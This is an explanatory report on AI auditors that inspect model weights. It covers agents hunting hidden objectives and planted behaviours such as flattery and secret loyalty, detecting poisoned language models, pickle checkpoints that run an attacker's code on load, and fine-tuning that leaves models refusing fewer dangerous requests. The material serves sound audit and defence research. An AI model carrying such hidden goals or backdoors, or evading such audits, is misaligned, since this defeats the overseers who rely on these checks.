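| Linear program with a direction from the model's own answers | 16,271 | 47.8% |

For the last row, Barry found the direction by applying a simple repetition detector to Qwen's answers, using no text written by Astra. The result is slightly worse, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than real answers did.

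Barry's method replaces the long search but not the diagnosis, because he already knew that the fault was looping and used the two layers that Astra had chosen. Wang and colleagues reach a similar judgement by showing that the edit is a special case of activation steering, a known technique in which researchers push a model's activations in a fixed direction to change its behaviour. They describe Astra as "acting like a clever researcher". Neel Nanda, who helped write the 2021 framework, also regards the work as ordinary interpretability research done by a model.

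An auditor that can apply known methods without supervision would be valuable even if it never invented one, because there are many models and few people skilled enough to audit them. The Qwen repair only partly tests whether an AI system can do this, because anyone who ran the model would have seen it loop, and the prompt had already suggested what to look for.

### Agents that question a model

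Other researchers have tested AI auditors on language models whose faults are harder to detect. In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that could converse with a model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, which show what is active inside the model as it runs. The agent audited a model that had been deliberately trained to pursue a hidden objective and had been used in an earlier contest between human teams. It uncovered the objective in 13% of single investigations. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%.

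AuditBench, a benchmark from 2026, extends this to 56 language models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or a secret political loyalty, and doesn't admit to it when asked. An investigating agent tries to find the behaviour with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts for the target, and needed no access to its internals. Interpretability tools helped in some cases, but several tools that produced good evidence on their own did little to help the agent succeed. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap. An agent may fail to follow up a useful clue, or never call the tool that would have produced it.

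## Whether differences in format stand in the way

An AI auditor must first open the target's checkpoint and work out which numbers belong where. This can take some effort because developers store weights in different file formats and build networks from different parts, but an auditor that can write code can overcome most of these differences by converting the file. Even if every developer used the same format, two models would still be hard to compare, because a weight's position in a network doesn't show what the weight does. This matters much less to an auditor that studies only one model.

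### What a checkpoint contains

PyTorch, a widely used library for building networks, usually saves a model as a list of named tensors. The safetensors format holds such a list and very little else. As Hugging Face's *safetensors* documentation explains, the file starts with 8 bytes that give the length of a header. The header is readable text, and the numbers follow it. For the nine-number adder, the header could look like this:

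```
{"hidden.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 2], "data_offsets": [0, 16]},
 "hidden.bias":   {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2],    "data_offsets": [16, 24]},
 "output.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1, 2], "data_offsets": [24, 32]},
 "output.bias":   {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [1],    "data_offsets": [32, 36]}}
```

"F32" means that each weight takes 32 bits, or 4 bytes, so the nine weights take 36 bytes. The offsets give the start and end of each tensor within those bytes. The weights are 1, 1, 1, −1, 0, −8, 1, −5 and 0.

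The rule that turns negative values into zero is in the architecture's code, not in this file. An auditor that multiplied and added the file's numbers without the rule would get 52 for the inputs 3 and 4, where the network gives 7. A language model usually comes with two other files. A configuration file names the architecture and lists settings such as the number of layers. A tokeniser file assigns a number to each piece of text, so an auditor can tell which piece each row of the input matrix represents.

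A checkpoint may also contain numbers that aren't weights. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* gives the example of a layer that stores running averages and a counter called `num_batches_tracked`. Claude Opus 5.5 had to use the averages to work out how long one of Ahmed's image networks had trained, which probably wouldn't have been necessary if it had had the counter.

GGUF, a format for running finished models with the ggml library, stores a model in one file. According to ggml's *gguf.md*, the file includes the settings, the tokeniser and the name of the architecture. But that name, such as "llama", is all the file gives to identify the formulas that combine the weights. Including the formulas themselves is only a proposed extension.

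### Opening a file can run code

By default, PyTorch saves checkpoints with pickle, Python's general tool for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can import and call functions. In a harmless example from Python's documentation, loading one short line of data runs an operating-system command that prints "hello world". An attacker could substitute a destructive command. An auditor that opened such a checkpoint carelessly could give control of its computer to whoever made the target.

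Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default accepted only tensors and a few other simple types. According to PyTorch's documentation, this restriction does not protect against files designed to overload the computer. Some old checkpoints load only with the restriction switched off. PyTorch also provides a function that lists what a file would import without running the file.

| | safetensors | GGUF | PyTorch file with pickle |
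|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor names, shapes and numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Settings and tokeniser | in separate files | in the same file | usually in separate files |
| Formulas of the architecture | no | no, only its name | no, only references to code |
| Can loading run hidden code? | no | not by design | yes, unless the loader blocks it |

Pickle is still widely used despite safer formats. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites figures of 2.1 billion monthly downloads of pickle models from Hugging Face in March 2025, up from 500 million two years earlier. *DITTO* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's own scanners labelled 5,840 of 8,859 pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", which leaves an auditor with many uncertain cases. *PickleBall* (2025) adds that developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle file next to it. An auditor should check that both files contain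 the same numbers, because a user may load the one the auditor didn't inspect.

Even a safetensors file may come with a program. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines models that need their own Python code, which runs when a user loads them. An auditor also has to read this code, to protect itself and because the code determines what the weights do.

### Decoding four-bit weights

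GGUF lets developers choose among about 30 number types, some of which use only 4 bits per weight. This is quantisation, which makes files smaller at some cost in precision. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so each small block of weights shares a scale, $s$. If $q$ is a code from 0 to 15, a simple scheme recovers the weight as

$w = s\,(q - 8)$

Suppose a block of eight weights has the scale 0.08 and the bytes C6 91 E8 4A. Each character is one code, with A to F standing for 10 to 15.

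| | C | 6 | 9 | 1 | E | 8 | 4 | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 12 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Code minus 8 | 4 | −2 | 1 | −7 | 6 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| Decoded weight | 0.32 | −0.16 | 0.08 | −0.56 | 0.48 | 0 | −0.32 | 0.16 |
| Original weight | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.05 | −0.56 | 0.46 | 0.02 | −0.29 | 0.17 |

Decoding takes one line of code, but it can't restore the original digits. Every weight between 0.28 and 0.36 becomes 0.32, so if further training moved the first weight from 0.31 to 0.33, the 4-bit file would show no change. A single large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole block. If the fourth weight were −5.6, the scale would have to be about 0.8, so 0.46 would become 0.8 and the other six weights would become zero. Smaller blocks limit this problem but require storing more scales. With 32 weights to a block and a 16-bit scale, each weight takes an average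 of (32 × 4 + 16) / 32 = 4.5 bits.

Mild rounding may hardly affect a network. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, rounding the image classifiers' weights to three decimals changed their accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points. Rounding to four bits is much coarser, and an average score can hide a change in rare behaviour. The number type can also matter a great deal, since some of the repaired radiotherapy networks stopped working properly in a 16-bit format. An auditor should therefore inspect the version that people will run, because a clean result for the full-precision file may not apply to its 4-bit copy.

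### Different names, layouts and parts

Some differences between model files are only in how tensors are named. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-0.8B before and after Astra's repair and found that only two tensors differed, the `mlp.down_proj` tensors in layers 15 and 19. In GGUF's standard naming, the layer 15 tensor would be `blk.15.ffn_down`. A script can translate between the two naming schemes with a short lookup table.

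Other files arrange the same numbers differently. An attention step uses query, key and value matrices, which some models store separately and others fuse into one tensor. Falcon, an older open model, fuses them in groups, each with several queries followed by one key and one value. With two groups of two queries, the order would be

$q_1\ q_2\ k_1\ v_1\ q_3\ q_4\ k_2\ v_2$

The GGUF version puts all the queries first, then the keys, then the values:

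$q_1\ q_2\ q_3\ q_4\ k_1\ k_2\ v_1\ v_2$

Both files describe the same network, but an auditor that assumed the wrong order would mistake the first key for the third query. GGUF has a metadata field for recording such layout changes.

Some networks have parts that others lack. In a mixture-of-experts model, each block contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a routing matrix chooses a few of them for each token. An auditor that finds something odd in one expert also has to work out which texts the routing matrix sends there. Mamba, another language-model design, updates a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The formula that Astra used to find copying heads doesn't work on Mamba, which has no query and key matrices to multiply. Converting the file to another format won't fix that, so the auditor needs a method suited to the new architecture.

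Converting a model from one format to another is routine programming. ggml lists the need for a separate conversion script for each architecture as a drawback of its older formats, but coding agents are good at writing such scripts. The agent can also check its work by running the original and converted models on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. An auditor that can't run code needs someone else to do the conversion and check it. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to find poisoned models without running code, they first had to write out the weights as plain text.

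If the architecture's code is missing, an auditor can infer much of the design, but not all of it, from the names and shapes of the tensors. A matrix with 1,024 rows could belong to 8 attention heads of 128 rows each or to 16 heads of 64. The shapes also don't show which function the network applies after each multiplication. The auditor can guess, run the model and check whether it produces sensible text. Most wrong guesses will produce gibberish, but a wrong guess about how the model tracks position might cause errors only in long texts.

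An auditor that isn't allowed to run the target has no such check, so missing code is most serious for the kind of audit Takehi and colleagues propose.

### The same function in different numbers

Suppose an auditor has the file, the code and full-precision weights for this network, which has one input and two hidden units:

$f(x) = 2\cdot\text{ReLU}(3x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$

ReLU turns negative values into zero. If $x$ is 2, the first unit gives 6, the second gives 1, and the output is 12 − 1 = 11.

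Swapping the two hidden units changes the order of the terms but not their sum. Next, multiply the incoming weight of the unit that computes ReLU(3x) by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The result is

$f(x) = -\text{ReLU}(x - 1) + 0.2\cdot\text{ReLU}(30x)$

If $x$ is 2, the output is −1 + 0.2 × 60 = 11, as before. The two versions agree for every other input because ReLU(10z) is always 10 times ReLU(z). *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the output unchanged.

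| | Original file | After swapping and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 3, 1 | 1, 30 |
| Biases | 0, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Outgoing weights | 2, −1 | −1, 0.2 |

The function is the same even though all six numbers have changed. Conversely, swapping only the two outgoing weights of the original network leaves the same numbers in the file but changes the output for $x = 2$ from 11 to −4.

*When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* turns this contrast into a test for auditors, using networks with eight hidden units. Reordering only the outgoing connections changed the prediction for at least 10 of 16 inputs in every network the study included, so a good auditor should notice it. Harmless reordering should leave the auditor's answer unchanged. Astra and Claude have handled this kind of reordering well in small networks.

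A layer with $n$ hidden units has

$n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 2 \times 1$

possible orders. For 10 units that is 3,628,800, and for one 32-unit layer of the game-playing networks it is about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$. For a layer of 1,536 units, like those in the small character-predicting model, the count has more than 4,200 digits. Rescaling adds infinitely many further versions.

Chance determines which version a network ends up with, because training starts from random values that influence which unit does which job. Two networks that learn the same task in separate runs will almost never have their units in the same order, so comparing them weight by weight makes little sense. For example, averaging each weight of the original $f$ with the weight in the same place in its swapped copy gives a network that computes ReLU(2x − 0.5). For $x = 2$ it outputs 3.5, while $f$ and its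 copy both output 11.

Reordering a language model's attention heads, or moving a factor from a normalising layer into the matrices that follow it, also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) made such changes to single blocks of two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.1 model. Moving factors between 0.5 and 2 lowered cosine similarity only to about 0.97 out of 1, but made a measure of the difference in size 7 to 23 times as large. An auditor that relied on the second measure might report heavy tampering in a model that behaves exactly as before.

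A model and its fine-tuned copy are much easier to compare. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually changes them only a little, so the units stay in the same positions. The same study found cosine similarities above 0.99 between models and their later versions.

### Matching units and measuring what stays the same

To compare models that developers trained separately, an auditor can try to match their hidden units. It describes each unit by a list of its weights, $a_i$ in one network and $b_j$ in the other, and looks for the pairing $\pi$ that gives the largest total similarity:

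$\sum_i a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)}$

Standard algorithms find the best pairing for a layer without trying all $n!$ orders. Reordering one layer also rearranges the weights of the next, so the program goes through the layers repeatedly until the pairings stop changing.

Han and colleagues describe how a 2023 method called Git Re-Basin aligned separately trained networks to merge them, and how later researchers extended this work to transformers, the family that includes most language models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) addresses much larger models and has to account for rescaling as well as reordering. Alignment works best for networks of the same design that have learned similar things. If one network has more units than the other, or has learned something the other hasn't, some units have no counterpart. Even a successful match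 shows only which units correspond, so the auditor still has to find out what they do.

Another remedy is to use quantities that reordering doesn't change. In the small example, ReLU(3x) switches on at $x = 0$ and adds a slope of 3 × 2 = 6 to the output. The other unit switches on at $x = 1$ and adds a slope of −1. After the swap and the rescaling, the slopes are still 30 × 0.2 = 6 and −1, so the same description fits every version of the network.

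For large matrices, researchers often use singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Reordering the rows doesn't change these values, but rescaling a row can. For example, the adder's hidden matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and both of its singular values are about 1.41. Multiplying the first row by 10 raises one of them to 14.1.

Singular values also leave out a lot, including which inputs trigger a fault. Swapping the columns of the adder's matrix keeps both singular values at 1.41 but changes which inputs the adder gets wrong. The original fails when the first input exceeds the second by more than 8, and the swapped version fails when the second exceeds the first by more than 8. A tool called WeightWatcher uses measures of this kind for a different purpose, to predict how well a network will handle new data.

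Matrix products keep more of this information. When no ReLU or similar step comes between two matrices, reordering or rescaling the values that pass between them changes both matrices but not their product. The formula for finding copying heads uses such products, which helps explain why it works on models that nobody has aligned with each other. Designers can also make trained weight readers ignore order, as *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) does by treating each hidden layer as an unordered set.

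### Fixed points at the input and output

A network's inputs and outputs have fixed positions because they represent things outside the network, such as the labelled squares in the game tests or the entries in a language model's vocabulary. If two models use the same tokeniser, a given row of the input matrix corresponds to the same piece of text in both.

Astra relied on this to pick out the language model that the Turing team had poisoned during training. The team had trained the clean and poisoned models separately, each with 190 million weights, so an auditor couldn't compare their hidden units one by one. But Astra could compare their vocabularies. In every run, it noticed that the input weights for a few special tokens, which hardly ever occur in normal text, looked trained in the poisoned model and untouched in the clean one. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but Goworek and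 colleagues think they came from the gibberish that the poisoned model had learned to produce.

An auditor also has to trust the labels. Someone could mislead it by supplying a tokeniser file with the entries in the wrong order, much as Ahmed's renumbered outputs misled Opus 5.5. An auditor that can run the model would probably notice, because the text would make no sense. It could also match hidden units between two models, whatever their order, by giving both models the same inputs and looking for units that respond alike.

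### Would knowing its own weights help an auditor?

Being a neural network does not by itself help a language model read other networks, because its weights produce its answers but are not part of the text it receives. If a developer gave it its own checkpoint, it would have to read the file like any other. Even if it knew what its own 500th hidden unit does, it would learn nothing from this about the 500th unit of a separately trained model. Such knowledge could help with a fine-tuned copy of itself, because fine-tuning leaves the units in place.

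The Turing team's results show no sign of special insight. The team (Goworek and colleagues) concludes that the models rely more on heuristics than on "innate or privileged understanding". Its test with malicious adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B also allows a rough comparison between a model from the target's family and one from another company. Qwen3.8-27B chose the right adapter in 14 of 32 cases, no better than guessing, while Astra chose it in 23. Astra is a much stronger model, so a small family advantage could still exist, but general skill clearly mattered more.

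## Whether the volume of numbers stands in the way

Converting a checkpoint to a convenient format doesn't reduce the number of weights. A person who read one weight per second without a break would need almost five hours for one of the game-playing networks, and about 32,000 years for a model with a trillion weights. An AI auditor is faster, but it also runs into limits if it has to read the weights as text.

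### Five tokens per weight

A weight rounded to three decimals, such as −0.180, takes about five tokens if the tokeniser keeps up to three digits together. The minus sign, the 0, the decimal point, the 180 and the comma before the next number are one token each. A tokeniser that separates every digit would need seven. At five tokens per weight, a game-playing network comes to

$17{,}253 \times 5 = 86{,}265 \text{ tokens}$

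A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Lee writes in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* that leading models have had context windows of around 1 million tokens for a couple of years. About 200,000 weights would fill a window that size, leaving no room to reason about them.

The largest open models are far bigger than this. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz quotes a researcher who cites Kimi K3 as an example of a model with trillions of weights. The last two columns of this table are calculated using five tokens per weight and an assumed price of $4 per million tokens.

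| Network | Weights | How the auditor worked | Tokens as text | Price of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy networks in *Weight Oracles* | about 2,000 | trained reader | 10,000 | $0.04 |
| Game players | 17,253 | numbers only | 86,000 | $0.35 |
| Image classifiers | about 125,000 | numbers only | 625,000 | $2.50 |
| Control policy for the car | about 172,000 | numbers only | 860,000 | $3.40 |
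| Models with copying heads | 7.2 million | code | 36 million | $144 |
| Poisoned language model | 190 million | text files, no code | 950 million | $3,800 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | about 800 million | code and forward passes | 4 billion | $16,000 |
| Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model | about 32 billion | not tested | 160 billion | $640,000 |
| An open model with a trillion weights | 1 trillion | not tested | 5 trillion | $20 million |

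The first four networks in the table would each fit in a single context window. Of these four, the largest that an auditor handled as numbers alone is the car's control policy, and the trillion-weight model is almost six million times as large.

A company that can afford to train a trillion-weight model could probably afford $20 million to have it read once. The bigger problem is that the auditor would have to read it in five million separate pieces. Even in the tiny character-predicting network, one matrix of 384 by 1,536 weights takes up about three windows. The auditor would have to write notes on each piece and then read the notes. At 1,000 tokens of notes per window, the first round would produce 5 billion tokens, which would fill another 5,000 windows. Each set of notes would have to summarize 200,000 weights, and the auditor would have to decide what to leave out before seeing the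 weights that those 200,000 connect to.

Even in a more compact notation that used one token per weight, the model would fill a million context windows and cost $4 million to read.

A model trained to read weights can take them in directly instead of as text. The reader in *Weight Oracles* takes in one row of at most 16 weights per token. At that rate, a network of 5 million weights needs more than 300,000 tokens, which is why the method becomes impractical at a few million weights. Larger models have longer rows. If one token could hold a row of 5,120 weights, a trillion weights would take about 195 million tokens, or 195 windows of a million tokens each. Nobody has shown that a reader can pack so many weights into a token and still use them.

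### Two terabytes on a disk

For a program, a trillion weights is a large file but a manageable one. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per weight, it takes up 2 terabytes. A fast disk that delivers 7 gigabytes per second can read it in

$2{,}000 \div 7 \approx 286 \text{ seconds}$

or just under five minutes. The program can load one tensor at a time, so it doesn't need 2 terabytes of memory. Along the way it can list the largest weights, measure each matrix or compare the file with another version.

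Harder calculations are also feasible. Suppose the model consists of about 15,600 matrices, each with 8,000 by 8,000 weights, and the auditor wants the singular values of each. A full decomposition of an $n$ by $n$ matrix takes very roughly $20n^3$ operations, or 10 trillion for a matrix this size. A graphics card that performs a trillion operations per second on this task would need 10 seconds per matrix and about 43 hours for the whole model. Fifty cards could do it in under an hour, because each matrix can be decomposed independently.

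Running the model takes more hardware. To answer at a useful speed, a trillion-weight model needs all its weights in fast memory, which takes at least 25 graphics cards with 80 gigabytes each, or about seven if the weights are quantised to four bits. An outside auditor may not have this hardware, but developers already have it to run their own models.

A frontier model has too many weights for an auditor to read as text, and feeding them all to a model trained to read weights is very hard. The volume is a much smaller obstacle for an auditor that writes code. If the auditor knows what counts as strange, it can write a program that goes through a trillion weights and lists the twenty strangest matrices, and that list fits easily in a context window.

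### Why a complete reading would not be enough

An auditor with a context window large enough for every weight would still have to work out what the weights do together. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, someone who looks inside a network sees only complicated numbers that the network repeatedly multiplies together.

The difficulty appears even in the nine-number adder, where no single weight determines whether raising the first input raises or lowers the output. The first input reaches the output by two paths. The weights multiply to 1 × 1 = 1 through the first hidden unit and to 1 × (−5) = −5 through the second. For inputs of 3 and 4, only the first unit is on, so raising the first input slightly raises the output by the same amount. For inputs of 10 and 1, both units are on and the effect is 1 − 5 = −4, so raising the first input slightly lowers the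 output by four times as much, although no weight has changed.

Paths multiply much faster than weights. A game-playing network has 17,253 weights, but the number of paths from an input through both hidden layers to an output is

$500 \times 32 \times 32 \times 5 = 2{,}560{,}000$

The 64 hidden units in the smaller network could in principle be on or off in $2^{64}$ combinations, about 18 billion billion, and each opens a different set of paths. The character-predicting network has $1{,}536^4$, or about 5.6 trillion, paths that use one hidden unit in each of its four blocks, not counting the routes through attention.

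A forward pass adds up all of a network's paths with a few matrix multiplications, without listing them, but only for one input. To know what the network does for every input, an auditor has to find some regularity in the paths, and seeing all the weights doesn't provide one. The Oxford team's language model, which couldn't chain multiplications in a single pass, had this problem on networks of only about 2,000 weights.

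### Smaller matrices and samples

One way to shrink the problem is to replace each matrix with a simpler one that is nearly the same. A low-rank summary keeps the $k$ directions in which the matrix stretches its inputs most:

$W \approx A B$

If $W$ has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains about 26 million weights. With $k = 16$, $A$ and $B$ together have 16 × (5,120 + 5,120) = 163,840 numbers, which is 160 times fewer. For an adapter, which consists of such a pair of thin matrices, nothing is lost. For an ordinary matrix, the summary leaves out every weaker direction, and a weak direction can matter. Take

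$W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$

A summary with $k = 1$ keeps the 10 and drops the 0.5. By the usual measure, the sum of the squared weights, it preserves 99.75% of the matrix. But if some rare input puts a 20 in the second position, the real matrix outputs 10 there and the summary outputs 0. *Weight Oracles* suggests that low-rank summaries may preserve the signs of a backdoor, but acknowledges that nobody has verified this. The summaries would also leave a frontier model too large to read as text. With 160 times fewer numbers, a trillion-weight model would still take 31 billion tokens.

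The auditor could instead look at a sample. Random samples are good for estimating averages, such as the typical size of a weight, and poor for finding something rare. If a fault involves $m$ columns of weights and the auditor inspects a random fraction $p$ of all columns, the chance that it misses every one is about

$(1 - p)^m$

Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which edited only 128 columns, shows how small $m$ can be. The Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) adds that the repair also raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 13.8% to 67.1%, and its score on following instructions from 21% to 62.3%. An auditor that inspected 1% of the columns at random would miss all 128 about 28% of the time. If a fault involved only ten columns, the auditor would miss them all about 90% of the time. Even if the sample included an edited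 column, the auditor would have to recognise it as edited with nothing to compare it to.

Choosing where to look works better. In the Turing team's test with two language models of 190 million weights, the weights came to about 1.9 billion tokens when written out as text. Goworek and colleagues report that Qwen3.8-27B's longest runs, which hit a limit of 300 turns, used around 10 million input tokens. That is at most about half a percent of the text, and probably less, because an agent usually has to reread its earlier turns. Qwen3.8-27B still identified the model poisoned throughout training in 23 of the 28 runs it finished. Astra also succeeded at this task, using evidence from a few rows of the input matrix. An auditor can therefore find a fault by reading very little of the file, if the fault leaves a trace where the auditor chooses to look.

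When the poison came from extra training at the end, the changes were small and spread across all the weights, so there was no small region to find. Qwen3.8-27B was right in only 8 of 21 finished runs, and another 11 runs ran out of turns.

### One job per neuron

A more ambitious way to shrink the problem is to describe a network's parts in words. Each hidden unit, often called a neuron, has thousands of weights in a large model. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, about 1.64 million in all. Every neuron has two sets of 5,120 incoming weights and one set of 5,120 outgoing weights. If one sentence could replace those 15,360 numbers, an auditor could work with a list of sentences.

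This only works if a neuron's function can be described in a sentence. For years, most researchers thought that few neurons were that simple. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic and the packing superposition.

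On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that challenges this. He works at Goodfire, which will analyse model internals for OpenAI. He had worked on some of the research that made the older view popular, but now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

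Cammarata's explanation for most of the remaining cases is that a neuron starts with one concept and adds related ones. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated. Another neuron responded to "pr", to scrambled-looking strings from web addresses, and to some Bengali. When he decoded the web addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

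Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative directions in which its activation can move. He estimates from what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for Kimi K3. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* notes that he describes the essay as a working hypothesis and has yet to publish a technical companion paper, so other researchers can't yet check how he arrived at the 90%.

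If the estimate is right, a model's size could even help an auditor. Cammarata compares the task to a crossword, where each answer limits the others, and says bigger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for something vague like "deception".

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. This is the most important objection to the 90% figure, because an investigator determined to find one concept behind a list of examples will often find one. The V-shape explanation is somewhat protected against this because it predicts which new pictures the neuron should ignore. The 90% figure will be convincing if descriptions of randomly chosen neurons pass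 the same kind of test and the same procedure fails on a network with random weights.

The improvement over earlier work is also hard to measure. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. He now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference, but a change of standard could explain part of it. Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% isn't directly comparable with the 90% figure, which also comes from a different model.

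Past enthusiasm for features is another reason for caution. Many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying features, which Goedecke describes as sets of neurons that fire together when a model processes some concept. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams then produced different feature maps of the same AI, and features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. One that seemed to represent "God" could respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

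Cammarata has some independent support for going back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features researchers extract with a separately trained network. Tracing a behaviour through neurons therefore need not involve more parts than tracing it through those features, though a person may still be unable to say what each part means.

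### The price of a label for every neuron

A program can label neurons by running the model on a large collection of texts, saving the passages that activate each neuron most, and asking a language model what those passages have in common. One pass through the texts is enough to collect passages for all the neurons. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the insides of models, has such labels for features of Qwen3-32B, based on 16,384 texts of 128 tokens each.

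Qwen3-32B's 1.64 million neurons have about 3.28 million poles. Suppose the language model sees twenty passages of 128 tokens for each pole, plus instructions, or about 3,000 tokens. At the same assumed price of $4 per million tokens, a label for every pole costs

$3.28 \text{ million} \times 3{,}000 \times \dfrac{\$4}{1 \text{ million}} \approx \$39{,}000$

A single look at twenty passages may produce a poor label. Neuronpedia's label for one feature, written by a small Google model, is "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". To do better, an agent would have to propose an explanation, write new texts to test it and revise it when it fails. If that takes 100,000 tokens per pole, the total rises to about $1.3 million. Both estimates are somewhat low because they use the input price for the language model's output. The $1.3 million is about twice the cost of reading all of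 Qwen3-32B's weights once, but spending it would produce descriptions that people and other programs can use. A random sample of 500 neurons would be enough to check a figure like Cammarata's 90%, and labelling it with the same care would cost about $400.

Goworek and colleagues think agents could take over this sort of work, because it is repetitive and already involves more material than people can read. They mention one Anthropic method that produces more text about a model's inner workings than the model itself writes.

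Working with features would not obviously take less work. *Qwen 3 32B BatchTopK SAEs* (Karvonen, 2026) includes a collection of about 65,000 features for one layer of the model, compared with 25,600 neurons in that layer. At that rate, all 64 layers would have over 4 million features.

Even a complete set of labels would have gaps. If Cammarata's estimate is right, between 65,000 and 130,000 poles would still have no explanation. The labels also depend on which texts the program ran. Neuronpedia's texts total about 2.1 million tokens. A phrase that appears once per 10 million tokens would have about a one-in-five chance of appearing in them, so a neuron that reacts to it might get a label for something else.

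Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects looks harmless, he suggests, but it could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Testing neurons one at a time is already practical. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, a program pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. The same neurons form about 98 billion pairs. Testing every pair, with each neuron pushed up or down, would produce 391 billion replies to that one question, about 442,000 times as many.

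An auditor can use code to multiply one neuron's outgoing weights by another's incoming weights, which measures how strongly the first drives the second. Doing this for the roughly 1.3 trillion pairs in Qwen3-32B would take a few hours on the graphics card assumed earlier. The auditor could then examine only the strongest connections. This would miss neurons that influence each other through attention, and pairs that have no connection but both feed a third neuron. The pointed-object and sock neurons could easily be such a pair.

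## Whether inspection can keep up with new versions

Carefully labelling every neuron in Qwen3-32B might cost $1.3 million. If the developer released a new version two months later, the labels would describe only the old one.

### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on an index that combines many benchmarks. The top-ranked model changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader stayed first for about seven weeks. People keep using a model after it loses first place, so an audit of it stays useful for longer than that. But new versions within a single family also come out quickly. Claude Opus 5 was released in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September.

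Many more new versions come from people who fine-tune open models. In July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B, according to *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025). A team that audited one a day would need about 11 years to audit them all.

Published investigations have been short by comparison. Astra took minutes on one of Liu and Yang's small networks, and the outside researchers who looked into the Hugging Face break-in took six days. Neither was a full audit of a frontier model, which might take longer, but even several weeks of work would fit between two releases. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators have often had only days to do their work.

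In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. So far, this has led to METR's team at Anthropic and the four assessors at OpenAI. Apollo and METR can start testing OpenAI's models before training ends, but the weights keep changing after they test a checkpoint. They therefore need to know how much of what they found still holds for the finished model.

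### What an old audit still covers

Whether inspection can keep up depends mostly on how the developer made the new version. If the developer trained it from scratch, its hidden units don't correspond to the old ones, so the old map of the network is useless. An auditor can still reuse the old tests and look for the old faults, since the developer may have used similar data.

Fine-tuning leaves a model's units in place, so an auditor who knew which attention heads copy earlier text in the old version would probably find them again in the new one.

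A new version of a model may behave very differently even if few of its weights have changed. Astra's repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B greatly improved the model's mathematics score by altering a tiny share of its weights. Changes for the worse can be just as easy to make, and the person who makes them may not notice. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which training on harmless material made models refuse fewer dangerous requests, flatter users more, or admit less often that they didn't know something. It gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a customer-support model on ordinary conversations and then has to wonder whether the model's refusals have weakened.

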